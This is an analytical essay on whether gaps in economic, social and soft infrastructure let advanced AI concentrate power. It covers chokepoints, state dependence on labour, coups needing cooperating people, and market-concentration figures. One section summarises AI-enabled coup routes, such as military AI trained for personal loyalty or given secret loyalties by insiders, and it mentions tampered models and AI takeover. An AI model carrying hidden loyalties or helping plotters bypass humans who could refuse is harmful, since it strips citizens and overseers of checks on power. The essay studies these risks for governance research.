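# Infrastructure gaps and the concentration of power from advanced AI

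## What counts as infrastructure, and what the claim about power says

Infrastructure is the facilities, services and institutions that much else in a society depends on, such as roads, power lines, hospitals, libraries, courts and regulators. Artificial intelligence (AI) has its own infrastructure, mainly specialised chips and the data centres that house them. It also enters societies where older infrastructure is uneven, so some people can reach a lawyer or an inspector when an automated decision goes against them, and others cannot. In 2020 Francois Roewer-Despres and Janelle Berscheid connected this unevenness with power. They argued that AI has tended to reinforce existing social structures and that gaps in key infrastructure stand in the way of anything better. Put bluntly, the claim is that AI concentrates power and its harms go unchecked because the institutions and services that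 would prevent this are missing. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as infrastructure, power and missing.

### Three kinds of infrastructure

Roewer-Despres and Berscheid took their categories from the World Economic Forum's *Strategic Infrastructure* (2012), a manual to help government leaders choose which public works to build first. The Forum was concerned with growth, social uplift and sustainability, and it cited a general assumption that each dollar of public investment in infrastructure adds 5 to 25 cents to a country's GDP. In 2020, Roewer-Despres and Berscheid used these planning categories in an argument about power.

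Economic infrastructure means physical assets that raise productivity, such as power grids and roads. For AI, it also includes chips, data centres and the cloud services through which their owners rent out computing capacity. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 per cent by value in the first quarter of 2026, and write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

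Social infrastructure means services and shared places that people rely on, such as clinics, welfare offices, legal aid, libraries and local newspapers. When a faulty algorithm stops someone's benefits, that person needs a welfare office with staff who can review the file. When a diagnostic program misjudges a patient, the patient needs a doctor with the time to question the diagnosis. For someone without a computer at home, a library may be the only place to use an AI system.

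Soft infrastructure means the institutions that keep a society in order, including laws, regulators, courts, professional standards and education. Examples are a law requiring AI developers to report serious accidents, a regulator with the right to inspect hiring software, and a course that teaches engineering students how such software goes wrong.

Some other writers divide infrastructure only into hard and soft, and count the health system, banks and payments, emergency services and even parks as soft. Here, health care counts as social infrastructure because people encounter it as a service. Local news and legal aid also count as social infrastructure, though both are awkward cases. A newspaper serves its readers but also does some of the work of an inspector, and legal aid is worth little without a court, which is soft infrastructure. Education counts as soft infrastructure because it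 matters to this argument as training for the people who build, buy and oversee AI. Finance is divided between economic infrastructure (payment networks) and soft infrastructure (the rules banks follow). These choices make little difference to the argument as long as they stay fixed.

An infrastructure gap is an asset, service or institution that is missing, too weak, or out of reach for the people who need it. The last kind is easy to overlook. A country with excellent courts still has a gap if some tenants cannot afford a lawyer.

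### The argument of 2020

Roewer-Despres and Berscheid were writing within a movement that called itself radical AI. The organisers of the *Resistance AI Workshop*, held the same year at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, wrote that AI research had been moving power to governments and companies and away from marginalised communities. They took the word "radical" from the activist and scholar Angela Davis, who defined it as "grasping things at the root". The movement wanted AI to centre on marginalised people, and Roewer-Despres and Berscheid asked why so little AI did.

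They argue that a developer who sets out only to build an impartial tool will build one that follows the existing distribution of power. This could happen because the buyer chooses what the tool is for and the data record what institutions did before. For example, a lending program that learns from past loans also learns whom banks used to turn away.

Companies also have little reason to correct this unless something forces them to face consequences. A tenant-screening company sells its program to landlords, so a wrongly rejected tenant cannot take his business elsewhere. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) argues that without legislation and reporting standards, developers have little incentive to admit to harms, because doing so increases their legal, financial and reputational risk. The public often fails to report harms too, because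 most people know little about them.

The 2020 authors think repairing systems case by case does not solve the problem. Each repair needs a victim who notices the harm, someone who listens and a company that cares, and the next product starts from the same conditions as the last. Public institutions could act as a counterweight, because they can impose duties on every company at once and give influence to people who have none in the market.

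The argument depends mostly on this appeal to public institutions, which is also the easiest step to doubt. Governments buy and run AI systems themselves, and the workshop's organisers listed them among those gaining power. A strong public institution is a counterweight only if someone can hold it to account too.

Roewer-Despres and Berscheid named four gaps in North America: regulatory, legal, support and educational. A regulatory gap means that no agency has the job of examining a system. A legal gap leaves a harmed person without a good claim, and a support gap leaves them without help in bringing one. An educational gap means that the people who build and buy such systems never learned what can go wrong. In the sorting above, the support gap is social and the other three are soft. None of the four concerns chips or data centres, which have since become the focus of the discussion.

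They draw a comparison with drug approval. A manufacturer must give a regulator evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In 2020, a company with a program for ranking job applicants needed no such approval in the United States or Canada. The comparison makes the missing institution easy to picture, but it makes the remedy look slightly better than it is. A medicine has a fixed composition and a stated use, whereas a general AI model may have thousands of uses that its developer never listed. Drug trials are also expensive, which favours large firms, so an approval system copied from medicine might reduce harm while also concentrating power.

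This short position paper describes the gaps and proposes judging new institutions by whether they put marginalised voices at the centre. It has no data, and does not compare places with stronger and weaker infrastructure or count harms in either. It is best read as a fairly modest hypothesis about who suffers when an automated system goes wrong.

### Power and its concentration

Later work extends the concern to control of whole societies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case in which one country, one company or even one person ends up with almost all global power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) connects the danger to infrastructure. It warns that taking part in society might come to require AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations, in addition to a cloud market that a few providers already dominate. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily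 language models help users who want to shift power, notes that a United Nations advisory body lists power concentration among the risks of AI and that Anthropic's policy prohibits assisting illegitimate concentration of power.

All of this needs a definition of power, and theorists have never agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces a long dispute between theorists who define power as an ability to act, such as Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt, and those who define it as a hold over other people, such as Max Weber and Robert Dahl. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can make B do what B otherwise would not. Stead and Hobbs borrow from Weber but define power broadly enough to cover both senses, as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist.

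A public library increases its users' power to do things without giving anyone power over others. A data centre lets its owner train AI models, and this becomes power over others once they need the computing capacity and cannot get it elsewhere. So a new public service may make people far more able to act without changing who makes decisions.

Power concentration is a shift of control over important decisions towards fewer people or organisations. Some writers use the phrase more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a category for power and resources gathering in certain groups and increasing inequality. A country could fit that description even if its courts and elections worked well.

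Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes nearly all important decisions and nobody can check its power. Stead and Hobbs break it into three conditions: AI must enable an actor to acquire the power, the actor must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that dominates the chip market may have partly met the first condition without being close to meeting the other two.

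*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how far power still is from being extremely concentrated. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men in the world are worth over $1 trillion. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. Hadshar thinks AI could change this drastically but concedes that it might not, partly because ordinary regulation, together with voters and the press defending their own position, may be enough to keep power spread out. This is the reverse of the 2020 argument, because it implies that if power stays distributed, it will be partly because the soft and social infrastructure kept working.

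People also disagree about how few must hold power for it to count as concentrated. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's post about the article, reports that some people worry mainly about one person or a handful in charge, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands with unchecked power. Some would count a takeover by AI systems as power concentration. The 2020 argument uses a narrower meaning, in which people or organisations hold the power and AI is their instrument.

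An older objection to making concentration the central concern comes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, power is a relation, not something that some people have more of, and domination persists in countries like the United States even though power is widely dispersed. AI could also cause harm without concentrating power. If a thousand small landlords each buy a screening program, and all the programs reject people with an old eviction on file, the same applicant is rejected by every landlord, though nobody has gained much control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

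### Harm that nobody checks

The word "unchecked" refers to the means of correction, which political science describes fairly exactly. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. It need not impose the consequences itself. In many countries, an ombudsman can only expose problems and make recommendations, and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

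Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and consultation, which people often mistake for it. A company can publish everything and still have no forum that reads it, asks questions and can impose consequences. Consultation comes before a decision, while accountability comes after. The same distinction applies to the 2020 proposal to put marginalised people at the centre. Asking them how to design a welfare algorithm lets them participate, but they hold the agency to account only if they can later demand an explanation and a bad one has consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's scheme to automated systems, comes close to this position in arguing that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum.

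Unchecked harm is harm that continues because nobody with the power to stop it detects it, hears of it or has a duty to act. For example, an error in a benefits formula may go unnoticed for years, claimants may notice it but have nobody to tell, or the minister may know about it but have no duty to fix it. A harm is not unchecked in this sense, however bad it is, if a regulator with a duty to weigh it has examined it and decided to tolerate it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same test to AI, based on whether the forum it answers to can request information, discuss it and impose a sanction, and concludes that today's AI fails in too many cases. The paper treats the AI as the party that must answer, but for questions about infrastructure it is usually more useful to treat the company or agency that runs the system as that party, since it can pay a fine or lose a contract.

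### Three claims that evidence can test

With these definitions the argument of 2020 comes apart into three claims:

1. Infrastructure shapes who has power.
2. Infrastructure gaps let harm from AI continue.
3. Filling a gap reduces the harm or spreads the power.

These claims are easy to confuse, and any of them could be true without the next. Control of chips might give a few companies great power in a country whose courts still stop most of the harm those companies do. The lack of a regulator might explain why a harm went on for years, but the regulator a government eventually sets up might have too few staff to be effective, or might listen mainly to the firms it oversees.

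Power may also shape infrastructure. *PowerBench* cites work by MacAskill and Assadi, and earlier work by Acemoglu and colleagues, on how those who hold political power shape the institutions that keep them in power. If causation runs mainly in this direction, infrastructure gaps are largely a symptom of concentrated power. In that case, legal aid is poor because the people who need it have no power, and a grant to legal aid would last only until someone powerful objected. The claim that infrastructure shapes power could still be true, since causes can run both ways, but a simple correlation between weak institutions and concentrated power does not support it.

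The claim is that filling gaps leads to less harm or more widely spread power. These are different results, and a measure that reduces harm can also concentrate power. Hadshar gives an extreme example, in which more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

The claims also require different evidence. Figures on who owns data centres help show who has power but provide little evidence about harm. Case histories can show how a harm escaped notice, but people write them because the harm occurred, so they cannot show how often the same gap did no damage. Finding out what filling a gap does requires comparing places or periods that have the check with those that lack it.

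### How the argument could become circular

Suppose an algorithm wrongly cut people's benefits for two years, even though there was an appeals tribunal, an ombudsman had powers to investigate, and a local paper ran the story. A defender of the 2020 argument can still reply that the infrastructure must have been too weak, or the harm would have stopped. This reply works for any harm, because weak infrastructure counts as a gap just as missing infrastructure does. No harm could then count against the claim that gaps let harm continue, because inferring the gap from the harm makes the claim true by definition.

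Economists ran into this trouble when they tried to show that good institutions make countries rich. *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues, 2004) found that most of the indicators of institutional quality used in that debate were conceptually unsuitable for the purpose. According to *Democracy, Dictators, and Growth*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, the indicators included law and order, bureaucratic quality and corruption, which are outcomes that tend to improve as a country gets richer, not constraints on those who govern. More objective measures, such as constitutional rules on judicial independence, did not predict growth in income per head. A written constitution may be a poor guide to what judges can actually do, but the result is still a warning that a strong association between institutions and good outcomes can vanish once the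 measure of institutions no longer includes the outcome.

Lists of AI governance gaps invite the same suspicion, because they tend to depend on which harm the writer fears. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) starts from the danger that an AI model might turn out to have abilities that threaten public safety. It also identifies four gaps: evaluating models, reporting the results to government, coordinating the response, and deciding who is responsible for defence against a given risk. None corresponds to the support or educational gaps of 2020. Working backwards from a feared harm is a sensible way to decide what to build, but it doesn't show that the missing thing caused the harm.

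The remedy is to specify the gap before looking at any harms. In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) proposes measuring the quality of a state's executive branch by its capacity (resources and professional staff) and autonomy, not its outputs. For an AI regulator, one could similarly record its budget, how many of its staff can examine a model, whether it can demand documents, and who can dismiss its head. One would also have to say which harm a stronger regulator should reduce, for whom and over what period. For example, the claim that agencies correct wrongful benefit cuts sooner if they must give claimants written reasons is testable, because it would be false if correction times were the same with and without this requirement.

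Power also has to be measured separately from ownership of chips. Otherwise, the claim that owning chips brings power is true by definition. An independent measure would be based on what owners can make others do, including whether they can raise prices without losing customers, cut off a user who has no alternative, or get a government to drop a rule it wanted.

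## Theory: how infrastructure gives some people power over others

Economists have long studied owners whose customers have nowhere else to go, mostly in railways, ports and telephone networks. Historians and political scientists have studied rulers who treat people tolerably well because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Scholars of coups have studied what happens when the people needed to carry out an unlawful order can refuse. Each of these literatures describes a way AI could concentrate power, and any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

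### Control of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input with few suppliers and no ready substitute, so its suppliers can deny it to everyone downstream. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) studies firms that do this, and defines foreclosure as a dominant firm's use of its power in one market to restrict output in another. Rey and Tirole call an input essential if users who are refused access cannot cheaply duplicate it. Most of their examples are infrastructure, such as a harbour, a railway bridge, a power grid and a computer operating system.

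A group of railway companies owned a key bridge across the Mississippi at St Louis and kept non-members off it. In 1912, the US Supreme Court ruled that this broke antitrust law. Owners can also exclude rivals less openly. The major American airlines developed the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. Until regulators intervened in 1984, smaller airlines seemed to pay a high price for access and to get poor positions on the screen, which hurt them because few travel agents looked far down the list.

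The owner of infrastructure that others need can profit by shutting some of them out, even when each extra sale looks profitable on its own. The Chicago school of economics long ago objected that the owner of the only bridge can simply charge a high toll, and that efficient railways can pay more than inefficient ones, so turning them away loses money. Rey and Tirole reply that the owner has trouble keeping a promise to limit its sales. Suppose a company is the only maker of some chip and sells a batch to an AI developer at a price that assumes few rivals will have it. Once the developer has paid, the company gains by selling to a rival too, which makes the first batch worth less. The developer foresees this and offers less from the start. If the chip company buys the developer or signs an exclusive contract with it, it no longer has this incentive to sell to rivals, and it recovers the lost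 profit.

A company that rents out data centres and also sells its own AI model has the same reason to favour its own model. Without refusing anyone, it could give rivals the newest chips a few months late, or charge a fixed fee that only very large customers can afford. Capping its prices may not help, because a firm that cannot profit from the bottleneck has more reason to degrade its rivals' access and profit in the adjacent market instead. Rey and Tirole also remark that antitrust authorities lack the expertise and staff for extensive cost studies. The power that comes with economic infrastructure therefore depends partly on soft infrastructure, in this case a regulator's ability to tell a fair price from an unfair one.

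Some chokepoints form only after people have started using a product. Herrera (2026) proposes in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. A hospital might choose among ten suppliers of diagnostic software and find five years later that its records, training and staffing all depend on the one it picked. Herrera connects this with what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, the capacity to shape the framework in which other people make their choices. Herrera presents these ideas as untested conceptual propositions.

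Governments can exploit chokepoints that they do not own. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that many networks grow unevenly, leaving a few nodes with far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over those nodes can watch what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman checked this argument against the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and it fitted both.

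Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs suitable domestic institutions and norms as well as authority over the node. A government that can't legally make a company hand over data, for example, has much less of a panopticon than one that can. Strong institutions may therefore add to a government's power as well as check it, because the laws that let it control companies at home may also let it coerce people abroad.

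People who depend on a chokepoint can weaken it by acting together or by developing a second supplier. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy describes the political scientist Victor Cha's proposal for "collective resilience", in which allies respond to economic coercion together. Developing a second supplier can be slow, since a chip factory takes years to build.

The economist Luigi Zingales adds that a company with market power can spend some of its profits on political influence, then use that influence to protect its market and earn more profit. He calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence. The tobacco industry shaped policy and public attitudes this way for decades. It eventually lost many of those fights, so the circle can break, but a great many people died before it did.

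### Four sources of power, and the reach of the state

The sociologist Michael Mann divided the sources of social power into ideological, economic, military and political. A preacher with a large following has ideological power, a mine owner has economic power, a general has military power, and whoever runs the central administration of a state has political power. People use one kind to gain another, as when a billionaire pays for an election campaign, but often inefficiently. The head of a tax office may have a lot of power over taxpayers without being rich or famous.

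The chokepoint argument starts with economic power, which endangers self-government mainly when the chokepoint's owner can convert it into other kinds of power. Limits on campaign spending, civilian control of the army, and a press with many owners all make this harder. A country with these barriers can probably tolerate more inequality in any single source of power than a country without them. Most of these barriers are soft infrastructure, and none requires breaking up a company.

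Mann uses "infrastructural power" to mean the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions there. Infrastructure in the ordinary sense, such as roads, contributes to this capacity, but so do a postal service, a census and a payroll tax. He contrasts it with despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone. An emperor might have had the despotic power to execute any courtier he disliked, but not the infrastructural power to tax a distant village reliably. A modern democracy has less despotic power, but enough infrastructural power to tax nearly every wage.

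AI could increase both the state's reach and its despotic power. Software that reads every tax return extends the state's reach, while software that replaces officials who would have objected to an instruction makes the state more despotic. The distinction is useful because people who want stronger public institutions usually want the state to have more reach, and people who fear the state usually fear despotism.

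*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power into five categories (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and gives more weight than Mann's list to control over what people know and which stories they believe. It also treats some AI systems as actors, alongside people, states and enterprises. Mann's list is older and simpler, and it fits the narrower question of what people and organisations can do with AI.

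### Rulers who need many people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they cannot run without them. People influence these systems visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly because the systems need them to do the work, pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Even dictators need people to staff the secret police. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states' reliance on their people pushed them to become more responsive, and it attributes mass education partly to the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

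The dependence is large. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, labour's share would fall, and so would households' power as consumers unless governments redistributed a great deal.

Some writers compare the possible effects of advanced AI to those of oil wealth in what political scientists call rentier states. A government with oil money has little need to tax its citizens, who then have less reason to take part in politics, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is a series of essays about a similar worry, and its title echoes the "resource curse" of oil economics. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*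 (2025) sums up the danger as AI becoming the dominant factor of production, which would reduce the incentive to invest in people.

Schools and clinics are such investments, so this is one way that losing power could lead to infrastructure gaps. A government that no longer needs healthy and literate workers will spend less on both, and people who are ill or cannot read are less able to object.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures to replace people with AI. An employer who hires a person takes on minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and payroll taxes, while AI labour carries few equivalent costs, so the law favours replacement. Companies and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make AI take them over sooner. In the most extreme version, serving AI operations becomes so much more profitable than serving people that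 nobody maintains the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. This outcome requires a very long series of failures, including every government failing to notice.

The comparison with oil has weaknesses. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. This suggests institutions built before a windfall may survive it, which would be a strong reason to build them early. Oil revenue also tends to go straight to the state, while AI profits go first to companies, which the state must then tax. A government that depends on AI revenue might therefore be weaker than an oil monarchy, because the companies could bargain with it.

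Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, pay less income tax than workers and seldom serve in the army, yet many democracies treat them generously. They vote in large numbers, which may be enough to secure this treatment as long as courts and officials enforce election results. A defender of the theory can reply that pensioners live among working relatives and that workers expect to become pensioners themselves, so the state has never faced an electorate made up only of people it does not need. Nobody knows whether voting would still protect people in such an electorate, and much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over this question.

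### Checks that need people who can refuse

A law that forbids an order only has an effect if someone refuses to carry out the order, reports it or stops it. That person needs time to read the order, enough information to see what is wrong with it, and enough security to refuse. A clerk who has ninety seconds per case can't read the order properly or learn enough to see what is wrong with it, and a clerk whose contract ends on Friday isn't secure enough to refuse.

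*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, applies this to the seizure of governments. A coup has always needed many people's cooperation, and AI could do the work of most of them. Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Developers could train the systems to obey a head of state personally, regardless of the law. An insider could give them a secret loyalty, which each generation of AI might then build into the next. An attacker with a large lead in hacking could also take them over. As examples of how many people large undertakings have needed, the article cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million to run.

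In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that the need for so many cooperating people "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates this limit. Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if all of k people carry it out, and each refuses with probability 5 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power k, or about 8 per cent for k = 50. If AI does the work of 45 of those people, so that k = 5, the chance rises to 77 per cent, even though nobody has become more obedient and the law hasn't changed.

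Punishment has a similar effect without any automation. If the fear of prison cuts each person's chance of refusing from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, an order that needs fifty people succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Reducing the fifty people to ten and leaving the penalty alone would give roughly the same result. In this model, protecting people who refuse can therefore greatly reduce an order's chance of success, and surveillance that helps a ruler find them can greatly increase it.

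The safeguard is even weaker if the commander can replace people who refuse. If each of the fifty has the original 5 per cent chance of refusing, only two or three will refuse on average. A commander who can dismiss up to five and carry on will therefore get the order through about 96 per cent of the time.

The assumption that people refuse independently matters most. People talk to one another and watch the same news, so they tend to refuse together or not at all. Suppose that nine times out of ten the order looks lawful and nobody refuses, while on the tenth people learn the truth and each refuses with probability one half. The average refusal rate is still 5 per cent, but the order now succeeds about 90 per cent of the time whether it needs five people or fifty. Adding people to the chain of command makes almost no difference here. It would help if people learned the truth more often,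 so a newspaper or an inspector might do more than another forty-five clerks.

Real coups look more like this second case. Hadshar cites three in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, sixty overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If each soldier independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, all 150 would comply about once in 2,200 attempts. But the plotters presumably chose people they trusted, and a list of successful coups leaves out the failures. The coups also depended on the rest of the army not intervening. Citing work by Naunihal Singh, Hadshar describes coups as coordination games, in which other forces may hold back because they fear bloodshed, think the coup is popular or cannot tell what is happening until it is over. An AI system could therefore help plotters as much by spreading confusion for a day as by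 driving a tank.

AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders, if their developers build them to. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so in the arithmetic above they count as roughly one person. They are an excellent check if the model is reliable, but if someone has tampered with it, there is no one else left to refuse.

### Three routes to extreme concentration

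Hadshar combines these mechanisms into three routes to extreme power concentration: power grabs, economic forces and "epistemic interference", which undermines people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Each route would wear down a different part of a country's infrastructure.

A power grab first attacks soft infrastructure by getting around the rules about who may command soldiers and officials, and the courts and professional norms that uphold those rules. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Even if plotters seized one government, they would be far from controlling everything, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today.

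Economic forces would mostly wear down social infrastructure because, as Drago and Laine worry, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies gains little from healthy or educated citizens. Economic infrastructure would expand, but fewer people would control it. Elections might continue, but technology could change so fast between them that voters would have little influence on what mattered. Hadshar also considers a country or company that "outgrows" the rest of the world by growing faster for long enough to own almost everything. This would be difficult because the leader would need to give up gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and start with over half of world GDP, which is more than twice any country's present share.

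Interference with what people know damages social infrastructure, such as news and libraries, and soft infrastructure, such as education and disclosure rules. Some of it would be deliberate, such as AI-run lobbying aimed at individual legislators. But public opinion may also drift without anyone intending it, if people come to rely on AI advisers that lean slightly towards the companies that made them. Hadshar calls such interference the least studied of the three and doubts that it alone would lead to extreme concentration of power.

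The three routes reinforce one another, because wealth makes a power grab easier to prepare and confusion makes both harder to resist. The experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which route matters most. All three depend heavily on AI that can replace people in most kinds of work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that if AI had stopped improving at that point, the worry would be a moderate concentration of power of a historically familiar kind.

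### Why power might stay spread

Competition could prevent much of this. If many companies sell good models cheaply, and some publish their models' weights (the trained numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run them), no supplier can force customers to accept harsh terms. Hadshar accepts that this could happen. AI might not speed up its own development enough to give one developer a lasting lead, or cheap access to smart models might even out differences in ability between people.

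This is a good objection to the chokepoint argument, but free models move part of the problem to chips as well as reducing it. Someone who downloads a free model still needs chips to run it, and whoever can afford more chips gets more work out of it. The objection is much weaker against the argument from dependence. Office workers lose their bargaining power whether one company automates their work or fifty competing companies do. Kulveit and colleagues treat competition as a cause of that loss, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may fall behind one that doesn't. On refusal, cheap models could help both sides. They might let a small newspaper search ten thousand contracts, and they might let a plotter do without staff who could refuse.

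A second reason for optimism is that people fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, societies slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although in the past new technologies have met with organised resistance, reinterpretation and sudden political reversals. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Mass alarm could therefore change the course of AI well before AI has removed anyone's power to object.

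This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts, protest and revolution, though mainly to explain why each would lose its force. A strike, for example, threatens little if nobody needs the strikers' work. But Jedlička's objection is stronger for the period when automation is still partial. Workers can then still strike, soldiers can refuse orders and voters can replace a government, and they all have good reason to act while these methods work. Kulveit and colleagues would have to reply that people will not see the danger in time, and their argument from dependence would then rest on a much less studied argument about what people know. Jedlička does not suggest that resistance would go well, and warns that the social conflict AI provokes could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

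If power becomes concentrated, it need not stay that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the steps that would make the concentration permanent: people hand over important authority, their ability to influence events declines, and then they lose every realistic means of getting it back. A government that lets AI allocate hospital beds has handed over some authority, but it can still take that authority back if it can switch suppliers, overrule the system or repeal the law.

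Concentrated power might become permanent if AI removed the ways it has usually ended. Hadshar points out that dictators die, whereas AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, and that a single dominant state would have no foreign rivals to fear. Both are reasons to expect recovery to be harder than in the past, but they depend on AI running an army and an economy without people. They give little reason to expect milder forms of concentration to be permanent, and countries have often recovered from those.

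The most serious objection to the 2020 argument is that every public institution meant as a counterweight also extends the government's reach. Kulveit and colleagues call the general problem a shifted burden. If automation takes people's wages and the state replaces them with payments, citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, which gives it economic leverage over them. Public rules about harmful AI content would similarly give officials more control over what people see.

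Mann's distinction offers a partial answer, because a state can have reach without despotism. People are cautious about criticising the government when an official can withdraw their benefits at will, but they are freer to criticise it when the law fixes that income and they can appeal to an independent court. The state also funds legal aid, which people sometimes use to sue it. In terms of the refusal example, such services increase the number of people who are able to refuse. But this answer works only while the government obeys its own courts, so it offers the least protection against a government that ignores them, which is the case people fear most.

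### What each theory predicts

If control of a chokepoint confers power, companies that own computing capacity are likely to treat a customer worse once the two sell competing AI products. That customer might wait longer for new chips or pay more than other customers of the same size. If it can move to another supplier within a few weeks at little cost, a large market share gives the owner much less power than it suggests. Farrell and Newman's theory also implies that governments with legal authority over a central supplier will use that authority against adversaries, while equally hostile governments without it will have to use other means.

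If the argument from dependence is right, then as governments raise less of their revenue from wages, they should spend less on the health and schooling of working-age people and pay less attention to what those people want. This should happen first in countries with weak courts and elections. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. These figures would measure how dispensable people had become, but not whether anyone had begun to treat them worse, since a generous democracy could have the same figures. The theory also predicts little visible change until automation is far advanced, which makes it hard to refute early.

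The argument about refusal is the easiest to test now, because it applies to ordinary offices as well as armies. If it is right, unlawful decisions should last longer before anyone stops them when an agency replaces the staff who review decisions, even if the law stays the same. The number of reviewers should matter a good deal if their refusals are mostly independent. If refusals are correlated, a small agency that must publish its reasons should catch more errors than a large one that works in secret.

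The theories also imply different effects for some policies, such as a government building a public data centre and giving every citizen free use of a capable AI model. Under the chokepoint theory, this should spread power because private suppliers lose power over their customers. Under the dependence theory, it changes little because the government still doesn't need the citizens' work, and it may make things worse by giving them one more thing the government could take away. Under the refusal theory, the effect depends on who can read citizens' queries, who can cut off an individual user, and how many people would have to agree before either could happen.

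## Measurements: who owns the economic infrastructure of AI

A chokepoint gives its owner power only if customers have few other places to go, so a search for chokepoints in AI starts with market shares. Economists usually combine these into the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of every supplier's share in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single supplier with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred equal suppliers score 100. Because of the squaring, a few large shares raise the index far more than many small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. A score of 2,500, for example, is equivalent to four equal firms. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to about five and a half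 equal firms.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for each layer of the AI supply chain, from the models people use down to the metals in the chips. One layer is advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of it, which adds 90², or 8,100, to the index. The rest of the market adds at most 100, if a single rival does all of it. The market is therefore about as concentrated as one with 1.2 equal firms.

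Cloud computing scores 1,410 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the same as a market of about seven equal firms. The actual market is less even. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 per cent of it, so their squared shares contribute at least 1,323 points, and all other firms combined contribute at most 87.

### From models to minerals

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
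| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

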